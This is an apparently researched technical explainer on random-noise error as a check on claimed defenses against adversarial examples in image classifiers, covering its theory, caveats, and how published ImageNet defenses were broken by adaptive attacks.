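# Error under random noise as a check on claimed defenses against adversarial examples

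## The proposed check and the terms it uses

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The model is usually an image classifier. For example, a neural network that labels a photograph "cat" with near certainty may label it "truck" after an attacker shifts every pixel by a percent or two in a computed pattern. Researchers have known of this effect in neural networks since 2013 and have since published hundreds of papers on defenses, which are changes to a classifier's training, architecture or input handling that are meant to keep the label correct. Few defenses have held up. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, counted more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

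Most of those defenses looked strong in their inventors' own tests. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Gilmer, Ford and colleagues, 2019) offered an easy way for outsiders to check such claims, called the noise check here. The tester adds large random noise to the test images and compares how many the defended classifier gets wrong with how many an undefended one does. If the defense has not cut the errors sharply, its claimed resistance to small, deliberate changes deserves suspicion.

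### Two measurements of one set

Every image is a list of numbers, so it is also a point in space. Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a dataset of colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. A classifier's error set is all the points in that space that it gets wrong.

The adversarial distance of an image $x$ is the distance from $x$ to the nearest point of the error set $E$:

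$$d(x,E)=\min_{x'\in E}\|x'-x\|$$

The double bars stand for a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change. The $L_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and the $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. People who propose a defense usually name a norm and a budget. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 1, a common choice is an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. Claiming 60% accuracy under attack at that budget means claiming that 60% of the test images have no error within 8/255 of them.

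Noise error is the fraction of images in the same test set that the classifier gets wrong after random noise is added to each clean (unmodified) image. The noise added to each pixel value is an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, called the noise level.

So the adversarial distance depends only on the closest error, while the noise error depends on how much of the space the error set fills at the distance where the noise lands. In $n$ dimensions nearly all Gaussian draws have about the same length, $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, so noise at $\sigma = 0.1$ moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 5.5 in the $L_2$ norm. A common $L_2$ budget for attackers on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, so the noise check samples a region about eleven times as far away as the attacker may go. For a classifier with a flat boundary, a short formula converts noise error into adversarial distance and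 back, though it is not obvious that errors so far away should reveal anything about nearby ones. For real networks the formula is an approximation, and most of the check's problems come from that.

### Why a failed attack proves little

Measuring adversarial distance would test a defense directly, but computing it exactly means solving an NP-hard problem for every test image, which is feasible only for small networks. An attack that finds an error at distance 0.3 shows that the adversarial distance is at most 0.3. A failed attack gives no bound, because a better attack might have worked. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes this as an asymmetry, since one working attack is enough to break a defense, but the defense's inventor has to show that no attack can work.

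Most attacks follow gradients. The gradient gives, for each pixel value, how fast the classifier's loss (a number for how wrong its output is) would rise if that value changed. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard method. For an $L_\infty$ budget it repeats the step

$$x_{i+1}=\mathrm{Proj}_B\big(x_i+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_i,y))\big)$$

where $y$ is the true label, $\alpha$ the step size, and $\mathrm{Proj}_B$ pulls the point back whenever it leaves the allowed region $B$. The answer depends on how hard one tries. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), which proposes a randomized defense, gives its accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 79.80% after ten PGD steps and 76.10% after a hundred. The true worst case lies at or below the last figure, and PGD alone cannot show how far below.

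A defense can also make the gradient useless while leaving the nearby errors where they were. This is gradient masking. Athalye and his co-authors found that defenses do it by design in three ways:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defense contains an operation without a usable derivative. Rounding pixel values is an example, since its derivative is zero almost everywhere.
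- Stochastic gradients come from randomness at test time. The gradient for one random draw can be a poor guide to the next.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations, such as feeding a network's output back into it many times over. The derivative through the whole chain shrinks towards zero or blows up.

Attackers can get around each kind of gradient masking. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the defense unchanged to get its output, but replaces the operation that masks the gradient with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the operation is a denoiser whose output nearly equals its input, the approximation can return the input unchanged. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many draws of the defense's randomness. For vanishing and exploding gradients, a change of variables lets the attacker search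 in a space where gradients neither vanish nor explode. Athalye and colleagues used these techniques to test nine defenses from a single 2018 conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the attacks broke six of those completely and one partly.

The field learned to insist on adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the particular defense. This helped less than hoped. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that the share of defenses whose inventors tried an adaptive attack rose from close to zero in 2017 to nearly all by 2020. They then broke all thirteen of the recent defenses they picked, almost all of which had already been evaluated with adaptive attacks. They also concluded that such attacks could not be automated. That now looks too strong. In the conference version of the benchmark mentioned above,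 by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), AI agents working without human help broke 37% of real-world defenses and 87% of versions rewritten as exercises. Better automation finds broken defenses faster, but a failed attack still doesn't prove that a defense works.

Attacks can also fail for reasons other than masking, even when a defense is weak. Current defense papers rely heavily on standard tools, and *DIGN* (2026) is typical in citing EOT, the attack suite AutoAttack, the gradient-free Square attack and the leaderboard RobustBench. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines a defense that gives every real class a dummy twin. The network is trained to put adversarial examples in the twin of the correct class, and a final step converts the twin back into the correct label. The gradients are usable, but AutoAttack optimizes for the wrong outcome.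 It pushes the image out of the true class and into the twin, so the final label is still correct. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 58.61% under AutoAttack and 29.52% under an attack that steered away from both classes.

Measuring noise error avoids this difficulty. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out that average-case robustness can often be measured by averaging over a few hundred or a few thousand random samples, whereas no such procedure exists for the worst case. Noise error is an average-case quantity, so measuring it only requires running the classifier on noisy inputs and counting mistakes. The measurement doesn't use gradients, which a defense could mask, or a loss function, which an evaluator could get wrong. If a defense leaves the errors where they were, random noise will still reach them at the same rate.

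But sampling can also miss rare failures. The same paper notes that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion. The noise check avoids this problem by increasing the noise until errors are common, which makes them easy to measure. The difficult step is using those errors to draw an inference about the region close to the image.

### The proposal and the reasons for it

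Gilmer, Ford, Carlini and Cubuk first asked whether adversarial examples are surprising, given how often classifiers fail on noisy images. They observed that attacks find errors at about the distances one would predict from the error rate under noise, and concluded that the two kinds of failure have a common cause. They therefore recommended testing defenses under noise, because if both failures come from one error set, a real improvement against attack should also reduce error under noise. The abstract of the ICML version calls noise error a "computationally tractable evaluation metric" for defenses.

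They also gave practical reasons for the check. To their knowledge, only one of the hundreds of papers on defenses had reported robustness figures that a third party had confirmed, partly, they thought, because the usual quantity is so hard to measure. They had also tried the check on defenses already known to be broken, including several for the large photograph dataset ImageNet, and none did better in Gaussian noise than an undefended model. And they argued that a classifier that fails on randomly corrupted images is already insecure, however well it resists tiny changes.

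These reasons are not equally good. Ease of measurement makes the check convenient but doesn't show that it is right. The track record shows that the check would have caught a set of known failures, but it gives little evidence of how often the check would also reject a sound defense, since nearly every defense on the list was broken. The security argument is partly about a different question. A researcher who claims robustness to changes of 8/255 makes no claim about heavy noise, and Carlini and colleagues insist that an attack counts as a break only if it stays within the conditions the defense was meant for. High error under noise is therefore never itself a break, but the common-cause argument makes it evidence about whether the defense is robust to adversarial examples.

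The strength of the evidence depends on which of two readings is used. On the strong reading, noise error must fall sharply if a defense works. Under the flat-boundary approximation, if an undefended model misclassifies 16% of the noisy copies of an image, a defense that doubled the adversarial distance would reduce that to about 2%. A modest drop, say from 16% to 12%, would then count against the defense almost as much as no drop.

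Under the weak reading, noise error that has not fallen at all is a reason to doubt the defense, and the next step is to test it more thoroughly with adaptive attacks.

One network that resists attack but does no better in noise would refute the strong reading. The check would raise a false alarm on that network, casting doubt on a robust defense. The weak reading still holds if such cases are rare. The opposite mistake is a false pass, in which a defense lowers noise error but still falls to an attack. Both readings allow false passes because they treat lower noise error as something a good defense should have, but not as sufficient to show that a defense is good.

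### How to run it

The undefended baseline should use the same architecture, training data and test images as the defended model, and differ only in the defense. When the defense is a filter in front of an existing classifier, the baseline is that classifier without the filter. The noise has to be added to the image before the filter, so that the whole defense runs as it would in use. Errors on clean images should be reported alongside the noise results, because some defenses reduce accuracy even without noise.

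The result should be a curve of error over many noise levels, because the two models can differ only at intermediate levels, and the useful range varies with the dataset and the network. At very low $\sigma$ both models make little more than their usual clean errors, and at very high $\sigma$ both are close to guessing, which on CIFAR-10 means about 90% error.

A third model, trained on images with Gaussian noise added, helps in interpreting the curves. The 2019 paper plots such a network, trained at $\sigma = 0.4$, next to the ImageNet defenses. It shows how far noise error can realistically fall. Without it, a flat curve for the defense might only mean that the noise had destroyed the images. The lowest realistic error is well above zero. A CIFAR-10 network trained on noise at $\sigma = 0.15$ reached 99.9% accuracy on its noisy training images but still misclassified 22.5% of test images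 in the same noise.

Small details of how images are processed can outweigh the effect being measured. Noise pushes some pixel values below 0 or above 1, and the tester must clip them for every model or for none. File format also matters. On the heaviest Gaussian noise setting of a public corruption benchmark, the same authors' noise-trained ImageNet network classified 57% of images correctly when they added the noise in memory, but only 10% when they used the benchmark's own copies, which its makers had saved as compressed JPEG files. The two sets of images look almost identical to a person.

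The statistics are simple. With $N$ noisy images and a true error rate $p$, the standard error of the measured rate is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

For $N$ = 10,000, the size of the CIFAR-10 test set, the standard error is about 0.1 percentage points at $p$ = 1% and 0.4 points at $p$ = 20%, so differences of several points between two models are easy to see. Very low error rates are harder to measure. Even no mistakes in 10,000 images is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as 0.03%. Repeating the measurement with fresh noise reduces the uncertainty due to the noise, but not the uncertainty due to the choice of test images. In the 2019 paper, each point on the curves comes from ten trials, and the error bars show one standard deviation.

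Measuring error under noise takes much less computation than a serious attack. Ten trials at six noise levels on 10,000 images take 600,000 forward passes per model. The hundred-step PGD attack in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* uses five restarts and averages five gradients at each step, so it would take 25 million gradient computations on 10,000 images.

### Random search is a different test

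Evaluators also use random noise in random-search attacks, which are easy to confuse with the noise check. In a random-search attack, the evaluator draws many random changes within the attacker's budget and looks for any that fool the classifier. These changes are much smaller than the noise in a noise check. For CIFAR-10 and an $L_2$ budget of 0.5, they correspond to a noise level of about 0.009, compared with roughly 0.1 in a noise check.

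At that size random noise almost never causes an error, even on an undefended network. A random change in 3,072 dimensions is spread over all of them, so it moves the image very little in the one direction that leads to an error. The 2019 paper includes a CIFAR-10 image with a known error only 0.12 away, well inside the budget. Random noise of total length 0.5 typically moves the image about 0.009 towards that error, so reaching it would take a draw about thirteen standard deviations from the mean. If the boundary is roughly flat there, no feasible number of draws will reach an error. At $\sigma = 0.05$, however, about 1.7% of noisy copies of the same image are misclassified, and about sixty draws will usually find one.

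Random search therefore provides no evidence of robustness when it finds nothing. It is informative only when it succeeds where a gradient attack has failed, because the gradient attack must then be broken. Athalye and his co-authors list this among five warning signs of masked gradients, and suggest 100,000 draws or more. A noise check instead compares how many errors models make, and every model should make many.

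The evaluation checklist that Carlini and colleagues published in February 2019 includes both tests. It lists random search under "special-case pitfalls" and advises trying at least 10,000 draws of the correct norm per image and confirming that they succeed less often than attacks with full access to the model. The longer explanation suggests starting far from the image and moving inwards after each success, with a few hundred thousand draws on about a hundred images. This search begins like a noise check, but its result is the smallest distance at which it found an error.

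The checklist includes the noise check among its "common pitfalls", in the form of Gaussian noise of increasing standard deviation. It groups noise with rotations, shifts and everyday image corruptions, and advises testing these broader kinds of change when a defense is supposed to improve robustness in general. It contrasts such defenses with adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples generated against it during training, and which targets one stated kind of attack. The checklist therefore uses noise more narrowly than Gilmer and his co-authors did, although Nicholas Carlini co-wrote both papers. Their original proposal also used noise to cast doubt on claims about small perturbations alone. The checklist says only that robust models "tend to be" more resistant to noise, which fits the weak reading, and it describes all its items as neither necessary nor sufficient.

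The proposed check requires that the defense not be trained on the changes used for testing. Training on Gaussian noise directly lowers the noise error, so the drop is no longer independent evidence that the defense works against anything else. The comparison network is deliberately trained on noise, which is harmless as long as nobody presents it as the defense being tested.

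## A linear classifier, where the check is exact

A linear classifier for two classes computes a weighted sum of the pixel values, $w\cdot x+b$, and chooses the label by its sign. The points where the sum equals zero form a flat boundary. If an image $x_0$ lies on the correct side and noise leaves its true label unchanged, the error set is everything on the other side. The half-space model therefore describes a linear classifier exactly, and the noise error at an image determines that image's adversarial distance.

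### From noise error to distance

The nearest error lies straight across the boundary, at an $L_2$ distance of

$$d=\frac{w\cdot x_0+b}{\|w\|_2}$$

Now add Gaussian noise. It has the same standard deviation in every direction, so the part that points towards the boundary is a single normal variable with standard deviation $\sigma$. The other 3,071 independent parts, for a CIFAR-10 image, slide the image parallel to the boundary and cannot change the label. The noisy copy is an error when the one part that matters exceeds $d$. Write $\mu$ for the noise error and $\Phi(t)$ for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. Then

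$$\mu=\Phi(-d/\sigma),\qquad\text{so}\qquad d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

For $\mu$ below one half, $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is negative and the distance comes out positive. (The same expression returns as the certified radius of a smoothed classifier, which takes a vote over noisy copies.)

Gilmer and colleagues work through a case with 1% error at $\sigma = 0.1$. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about −2.33, the nearest error is at distance 0.23. This distance doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, but the length of the noise does. In three dimensions, typical noise has length 0.17, which is shorter than the distance to the error. In 3,072 dimensions, its length is 5.54, about 24 times the distance to the error. Errors found that far away can still reveal one nearby, because a flat boundary puts all the errors in the same half-space.

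The formula gives an $L_2$ distance, whereas many defenses claim robustness in $L_\infty$. For a flat boundary the conversion follows from distance formulas that Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, derive:

$$d_2=d_\infty\,\frac{\|w\|_1}{\|w\|_2}$$

The ratio of norms is 1 if the classifier uses a single pixel value and about 55 if it weights all 3,072 equally. An $L_\infty$ distance of 8/255 can therefore correspond to an $L_2$ distance from 0.03 to 1.74. Two linear classifiers can have the same noise error even though one has 55 times the $L_\infty$ distance of the other. Even in the linear case, the check is exact only for $L_2$ claims, because applying it to $L_\infty$ claims also assumes that the defense did not change how the classifier spreads its weight over the pixel values.

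### How sharp the fall should be

Suppose an undefended classifier has its nearest error at distance 0.25 for every image, and a defense doubles this distance to 0.5. The formula gives the noise error before and after the defense.

| Noise level $\sigma$ | Typical noise length on CIFAR-10 | Noise error at distance 0.25 | Noise error at distance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.8 | 0.00003% | effectively zero |
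| 0.1 | 5.5 | 0.6% | 0.00003% |
| 0.25 | 13.9 | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 27.7 | 30.9% | 15.9% |
| 1 | 55.4 | 40.1% | 30.9% |

The earlier example of a fall from 16% to about 2%, a factor of seven, comes from the row for $\sigma = 0.25$. If the error rate fell only to 12%, the defense would have moved the boundary from a distance of 0.25 to 0.29.

At $\sigma = 0.1$ the predicted error for the defended model is about 3 in 10 million. Ten noisy copies of each of the 10,000 test images would contain 0.03 such errors on average, so the tester would see none and could not tell a distance of 0.5 from a distance of 5. The undefended model's 0.6% is also hard to measure, because an ordinary CIFAR-10 network already gets about 5% of clean images wrong. The noise therefore has to be large. The gap between the two models, in percentage points, is widest when $\sigma$ is about one and a half times the original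 distance. Here that is $\sigma = 0.37$, where the predicted error is 25% for the undefended model and 9% for the defended one.

Real networks don't reach these low error rates in heavy noise, even when trained on it. At $\sigma = 0.25$, the noise-trained CIFAR-10 network of Gilmer and colleagues still misclassified 37.8% of the test images, so a sound defense may reduce the error by less than a factor of seven.

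The required error rate falls very quickly as the distance grows. At $\sigma = 0.6$, a linear classifier would need an error rate below $10^{-15}$ for its nearest error to be more than 5 away. Gilmer and colleagues inferred that substantial $L_2$ robustness on ImageNet will probably require either near-perfect accuracy in heavy noise or a model that is far from linear. The second possibility is a problem for the check because the formula assumes a linear classifier.

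### How closely real networks follow the formula

The theory is older than the noise check. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, distinguished robustness to random noise from robustness to attack, using linear and quadratic classifiers as examples. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied how far one has to go in a random direction before reaching an error. If the boundary is flat, this distance in $n$ dimensions is of the order of $\sqrt{n}$ times the adversarial distance, because only about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of a random step points towards the boundary. They proved that this also holds for curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough.

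They also covered an intermediate case, in which the attacker looks for the smallest successful change within a random $m$-dimensional subspace. Its size is about $\sqrt{n/m}$ times the adversarial distance, a factor of only ten when $m$ is 1% of $n$. They tested this on four networks, from LeNet on handwritten digits to VGG-19 on ImageNet, using 1,000 images for each. The measured distances averaged 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted ones, for subspaces as small as 1% of the full dimension.

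The agreement is close, but on CIFAR-10 a 1% subspace still gives the attacker 31 dimensions to choose among, whereas the noise check uses completely random directions. The proof's condition on curvature becomes stricter as $m$ shrinks. For a single random direction in 3,072 dimensions, it requires the boundary's radius of curvature to be at least 15,000 times the adversarial distance. Fawzi and colleagues considered the curvature too hard to estimate numerically in so many dimensions, so they looked at two-dimensional slices through the boundary. In these slices, the boundary was nearly straight except where the regions of several classes met.

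Unfortunately, a boundary can look straight in a slice and still be curved enough to ruin the formula. Take an image whose nearest error is at 0.23, and let the boundary be part of a sphere of radius 100 that curves around the image. Noise at $\sigma = 0.1$ carries the image about $s = 5.54$ sideways. Over that distance a boundary with radius of curvature $R$ comes closer by roughly

$$\frac{s^2}{2R}=\frac{5.54^2}{200}\approx 0.15$$

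A bend of 0.15 toward the image would be too small to notice in a plot wide enough to show the noise. But it leaves a gap of only 0.08 for the noise to cross, which raises the noise error from 1% for a flat boundary to 21%. If the boundary curves away from the image by the same amount, the noise error is 0.006%. The adversarial distance is 0.23 in all three cases. The effect is large because small contributions from curvature in thousands of directions add up, but a slice shows only one of those directions.

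So using the formula on real networks has to be justified mainly by direct measurement. Franceschi and colleagues extended the theory to Gaussian and other noise, assuming that the boundary near the image stays between two parallel planes. They fitted one constant on a linear classifier of handwritten digits and used it to predict how much noise (drawn uniformly from a ball, in several norms) would make VGG-19 misclassify 1.5% of noisy copies of an image. The predictions for 200 ImageNet images were accurate.

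Gilmer and colleagues tested the relationship that the noise check uses. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error in $L_2$. Under the half-space model, the distance to that error should be 2.33 times the noise level. They tested CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks with ordinary training, networks trained on noise, and an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Most points in their plots lie close to the predicted line. The adversarially trained network departs from it the most, with errors farther away than predicted from its error rate under noise.

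This is good evidence that the half-space model gives the right scale for typical images, but weaker evidence about any particular image, because each plotted point is the median of 50 images. PGD also searched only up to a distance of 1, and the true distances may be shorter than those it found.

The paper gives numbers for a few single images as well. One is the CIFAR-10 image mentioned earlier, with 1.7% error at $\sigma = 0.05$. The formula puts its nearest error at 0.11, and PGD found one at 0.12. The noisy errors also lie in a consistent direction. Each is about 2.8 from the clean image, but the average of a large number of them is only 0.33 away, and the network misclassifies that average too. This is what one would expect of a half-space, where any average of errors is itself an error. For a second CIFAR-10 image, with 0.21% error at $\sigma = 0.04$, the formula gives 0.115 and the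 attack found an error at 0.159. (The paper prints a prediction of 0.081, which doesn't follow from its stated error rate.)

A photograph of a panda from ImageNet fits the formula less well. At $\sigma = 0.08$ the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle", and from that rate the formula gives a distance of 0.246 to the nearest poodle error. An attack aimed at a specific wrong label found an error at 0.189. But an attack that could aim for any wrong label found one at 0.024, which the network labelled "indri". That is about a tenth of the distance calculated for poodle, because a calculation based on one wrong label gives no information about the others.

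Classifiers with many classes have many boundaries. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) gives the exact noise error for a linear classifier with any number of classes. The formula uses a multivariate normal distribution, because a noisy copy of the input can cross two boundaries at once and should be counted only once. For example, nine boundaries at right angles to one another, all at distance 0.25, give a combined noise error of 5.4% at $\sigma = 0.1$. The single-boundary formula converts this to a distance of 0.16, which is too short by about a third. Han and colleagues found that the boundaries in trained networks were far from perpendicular, so the size of the correction depends on the network. This affects the comparison between models in a noise check less than it affects the distances, since both models have the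 same number of classes.

Han and colleagues also tested how well a linear approximation predicts the noise error of a CIFAR-10 network. The approximation became less accurate as the noise level $\sigma$ rose. It stayed accurate up to higher noise levels for networks they had made more robust by penalizing large gradients in training. This is a problem for the noise check because the tester needs large noise to get enough errors to count, but the linear approximation is least accurate when the noise is large.

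### Noisy images and clean images

The second argument in the 2019 paper makes no assumption about the shape of the boundary. It uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which the mathematician Christer Borell published in 1975. Suppose that noise of level $\sigma$ around an image lands in the error set with probability $\mu$, where $\mu$ is below one half. Then for any error set whatever,

$$\text{median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error}\;\le\;-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

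with equality when the error set is a half-space. If 1% of noisy copies at $\sigma = 0.1$ are errors, at least half of the noisy copies have an error within 0.23. A fuller version of the theorem gives the proportion at other distances, and at least 99% have one within 0.47.

Gilmer and colleagues compared five networks with this limit. They drew 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, ran PGD for 200 steps from every copy, and took the median distance to the errors they found. The results were close to the limit, so a defense could move the errors much further from the noisy copies only by reducing the error rate in noise.

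The theorem applies to typical draws from the noise, not to the clean image, even though its right-hand side is the same expression as in the linear case. Typical draws are 5.54 away from the clean image, and practically no noise lands within a distance of 4. One could therefore correct every error within that distance without measurably changing $\mu$, and the inequality would still hold. The clean image would then have an adversarial distance of at least 4, with 1% of its noisy copies still misclassified.

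A similar bound does cover clean data if the data fill the space evenly enough. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) uses artificial data that cover the surface of a high-dimensional sphere. An error set containing 1% of these data is close to the average data point, whichever model made the errors. The error set that stays furthest away is a cap, the part of the sphere cut off by a half-space. Photographs may be different. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, noted that it was unclear whether such theorems apply to real image data, and developed a way to measure the relevant property. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, compared the same images at several resolutions. They found that each class occupies a small part of the space and that this part shrinks exponentially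 as the dimension grows, contrary to what most of the theorems assume.

So geometry alone doesn't force a robust classifier to do well in noise. Suppose a classifier gives the correct label at every point within 0.5 of a clean image and a wrong label everywhere else. (This requires that images of different classes be more than 1 apart.) The classifier is then robust up to an $L_2$ budget of 0.5 on every image. But noise at $\sigma = 0.1$ moves an image by 5.54, give or take 0.07, so the noisy copy always lands more than 0.5 from the original. It won't land within 0.5 of another clean image either, because random noise is nearly perpendicular to the line between any two images and moves the copy away from both. The error under noise is therefore practically 100%. Even at $\sigma = 0.01$, the noise has length 0.55 and nearly every copy is misclassified, so the check would reject this classifier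 even though its claimed robustness is real.

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) uses a similar construction to prove that a robust classifier exists whenever the classes occupy small regions that are far enough apart. In the simplest case, the classifier predicts each class on that class's region and everywhere within the attacker's budget of it. The proof does not depend on its predictions elsewhere, so those can all be wrong. The theorem shows that such classifiers exist but does not provide a way to train them.

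Ordinary networks are nothing like the counterexample. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) measured the set of inputs that a standard CIFAR-10 network assigns to one class with at least 90% confidence. By its main measure, the set extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for the real photographs of a class. Such a network therefore extends its labels far beyond the data rather than confining them to small balls. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also found that attacks get easier as resolution rises, even though the data become more localized, so the networks they trained are less robust than the data would allow. A defense would have to change the geometry a great deal to make the check fail as badly as it does in the counterexample. Milder failures are possible, though, and one adversarially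 trained network for the handwritten digits of MNIST is robust but does worse in noise.

### How averaging hides a gain

Even with perfectly flat boundaries, the noise check can miss a large improvement. The formula applies to a single image, but testers usually report the average error over the test set. Some images are closer to an error than others, and at low noise levels the few closest ones produce most of the mistakes.

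Suppose that 90% of the images have their nearest error at distance 0.25 and the other 10% at 0.05. At $\sigma = 0.1$ the first group has a noise error of 0.6% and the second 30.9%, so the average is

$$0.9\times 0.6\%+0.1\times 30.9\%\approx 3.6\%$$

Suppose a defense doubles the distance for the first group and does nothing for the second. The first group's errors nearly disappear, but the average falls only to 3.1%. Someone who expected a sharp fall in noise error would conclude that the defense had failed, even though it raised accuracy from zero to 90% against an attacker with a budget of 0.4. Applying the formula to the two averages is even more misleading, because it gives a "distance" that rises only from 0.18 to 0.19 when the distance has doubled for nine images in ten.

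The gain reappears at larger noise. At $\sigma = 0.25$, the same defense reduces the average from 18.5% to 6.3%, because the first group now accounts for most of the errors. A tester who measured only at $\sigma = 0.1$ would reject a defense that the rest of the curve supports.

Real networks show the same kind of unevenness. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network on noise at $\sigma = 0.1$ and measured the noise error separately for each CIFAR-10 test image. About 40% of the images had an error rate of at least one in a thousand. The other 60% added at most 0.06 percentage points to the average error, so almost all of the mistakes came from the 40%. A defense could therefore greatly increase the distance for most of the test set while barely changing the average error at that noise level.

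The remedy is to measure noise error for each image and compare the distributions, as the plots of 1% noise levels do. This takes more computation because each image needs many noisy copies. With 1,000 copies and a true error rate of 1%, the standard error is 0.3 percentage points, and Han and colleagues needed about 10,000 copies per image for their estimates to settle. Even at 1,000 copies, the full CIFAR-10 test set takes 10 million forward passes per noise level. A few hundred randomly chosen images would be enough to show whether a flat average hides a large group that the defense has helped.

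## ImageNet defenses that hid their gradients

The main test of the noise check on published defenses used ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Gilmer and colleagues took six defenses that other researchers had already broken and measured their accuracy under Gaussian noise. Each defense alters the image before it reaches an otherwise ordinary classifier. Inception-v3, the classifier in many of these experiments, takes images of 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values each, or 268,203 numbers. These images are much larger than those in CIFAR-10, so noise at a given level moves them about nine times as far.

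### What the six defenses do to an image

In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tested bit-depth reduction, JPEG compression and total variance minimization, among other filters. Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel value to one of a few levels, eight in their version. JPEG compression splits the image into small blocks, measures the coarse and fine detail in each, and rounds those measurements. Both methods are meant to erase small adversarial changes by rounding.

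Total variance minimization drops pixel values at random, each with probability one half, and rebuilds the image from the rest. The rebuilt image $z$ is the solution of

$$\min_z\;\|M\odot(z-x)\|_2+\lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(z)$$

where $M$ is 1 for the pixel values it keeps and 0 for the others. $\mathrm{TV}(z)$ adds up the differences between neighbouring rows and columns, so the second term favours smooth images. An attacker would have to differentiate through the solver, and would not know which pixels it was going to drop.

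Guo and his co-authors considered these obstacles a strength, arguing that a good filter should be both non-differentiable and random. After they retrained the classifier on filtered images, total variance minimization kept 31% to 48% accuracy, depending on the attack, compared with 66% on clean images. The $L_2$ norm of the adversarial changes averaged 6% of the image's own norm. Bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression did worse in this test, and Guo and his co-authors called them weak defenses.

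*Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (Prakash, Moran and colleagues, 2018) proposed a defense that replaces about 100 pixels, roughly 0.1% of the image, with randomly chosen neighbours. It is more likely to replace pixels away from the main object. A second step removes some of the resulting noise by shrinking the image's wavelet coefficients, which record detail at several scales. The pixel replacements have no useful derivative. Accuracy was measured only on images that the classifier got right before the attack. Six attacks reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to between 5% and 26%. With the defense and a majority vote over ten runs, accuracy under the same attacks was between 81.5% and 98.0%.

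*Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017) introduced a neural network that corrects an image before it is classified. An ordinary denoiser learns to match the pixels of the clean image. Liao's team found that this left small errors which grew from layer to layer in the classifier, so they trained theirs to match the activations that the clean image produces near the classifier's output. The training set held 210,000 adversarial images, with changes of up to 16/255. At an $L_\infty$ budget of 4/255, the denoiser raised accuracy from 14.5% to 75.2%, almost as high as on clean images. Yet its output differed more from the clean image, pixel by pixel, than the adversarial image did. It seems to have worked partly by adding changes that favoured the right label.

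Finally, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, resized each image to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels and placed it at random in a 331-pixel frame of zeros. This gives 12,528 possible arrangements. An attacker can compute the gradient for any one of them, but will probably face another at test time. Adversarial images that cut Inception-v3's accuracy from 100% to 0% cut it only to 96.9% when the random layers were added. When the same attack method targeted 21 arrangements at once, accuracy fell to 62.9%, and a cruder one-step attack with a budget of 10/255 cut it to 32.8%. Xie and colleagues called an attack on all the arrangements "computationally impossible".

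The guided denoiser and random resizing, each combined with adversarially trained networks, also took first and second place among 107 teams in a competition that Google Brain organized in 2017. The organizers scored every defense against all the submitted attacks, which is a much weaker test than an adaptive attack on one defense.

### How the attacks succeeded

Most of the designers' own tests used attackers who did not know about the defense. Liao and colleagues call their main tests "white-box", which normally means that the attacker has full access, but admit in a footnote that "oblivious" would be the right word. Such a test shows that adversarial images made to fool the classifier alone stop working once a filter has altered them. It does not show whether other adversarial images, just as close to the original, can fool the filter and classifier together.

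Athalye and colleagues found that they do. For bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression, they used BPDA with the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, as the stand-in. For total variance minimization they added EOT to deal with the random choice of pixels. The strongest of Guo's filters had kept more than 60% accuracy at the smallest budget in the original paper, an $L_2$ change of 1% of the image's length. At that budget the new attack reduced accuracy to 0%. The change amounts to a root-mean-square difference of 0.005 per pixel value, or an $L_2$ distance of about 2.6 for a 299-pixel image. (The paper's text has 0.05, but its table has 0.005, and only 0.005 fits a change of 1%.)

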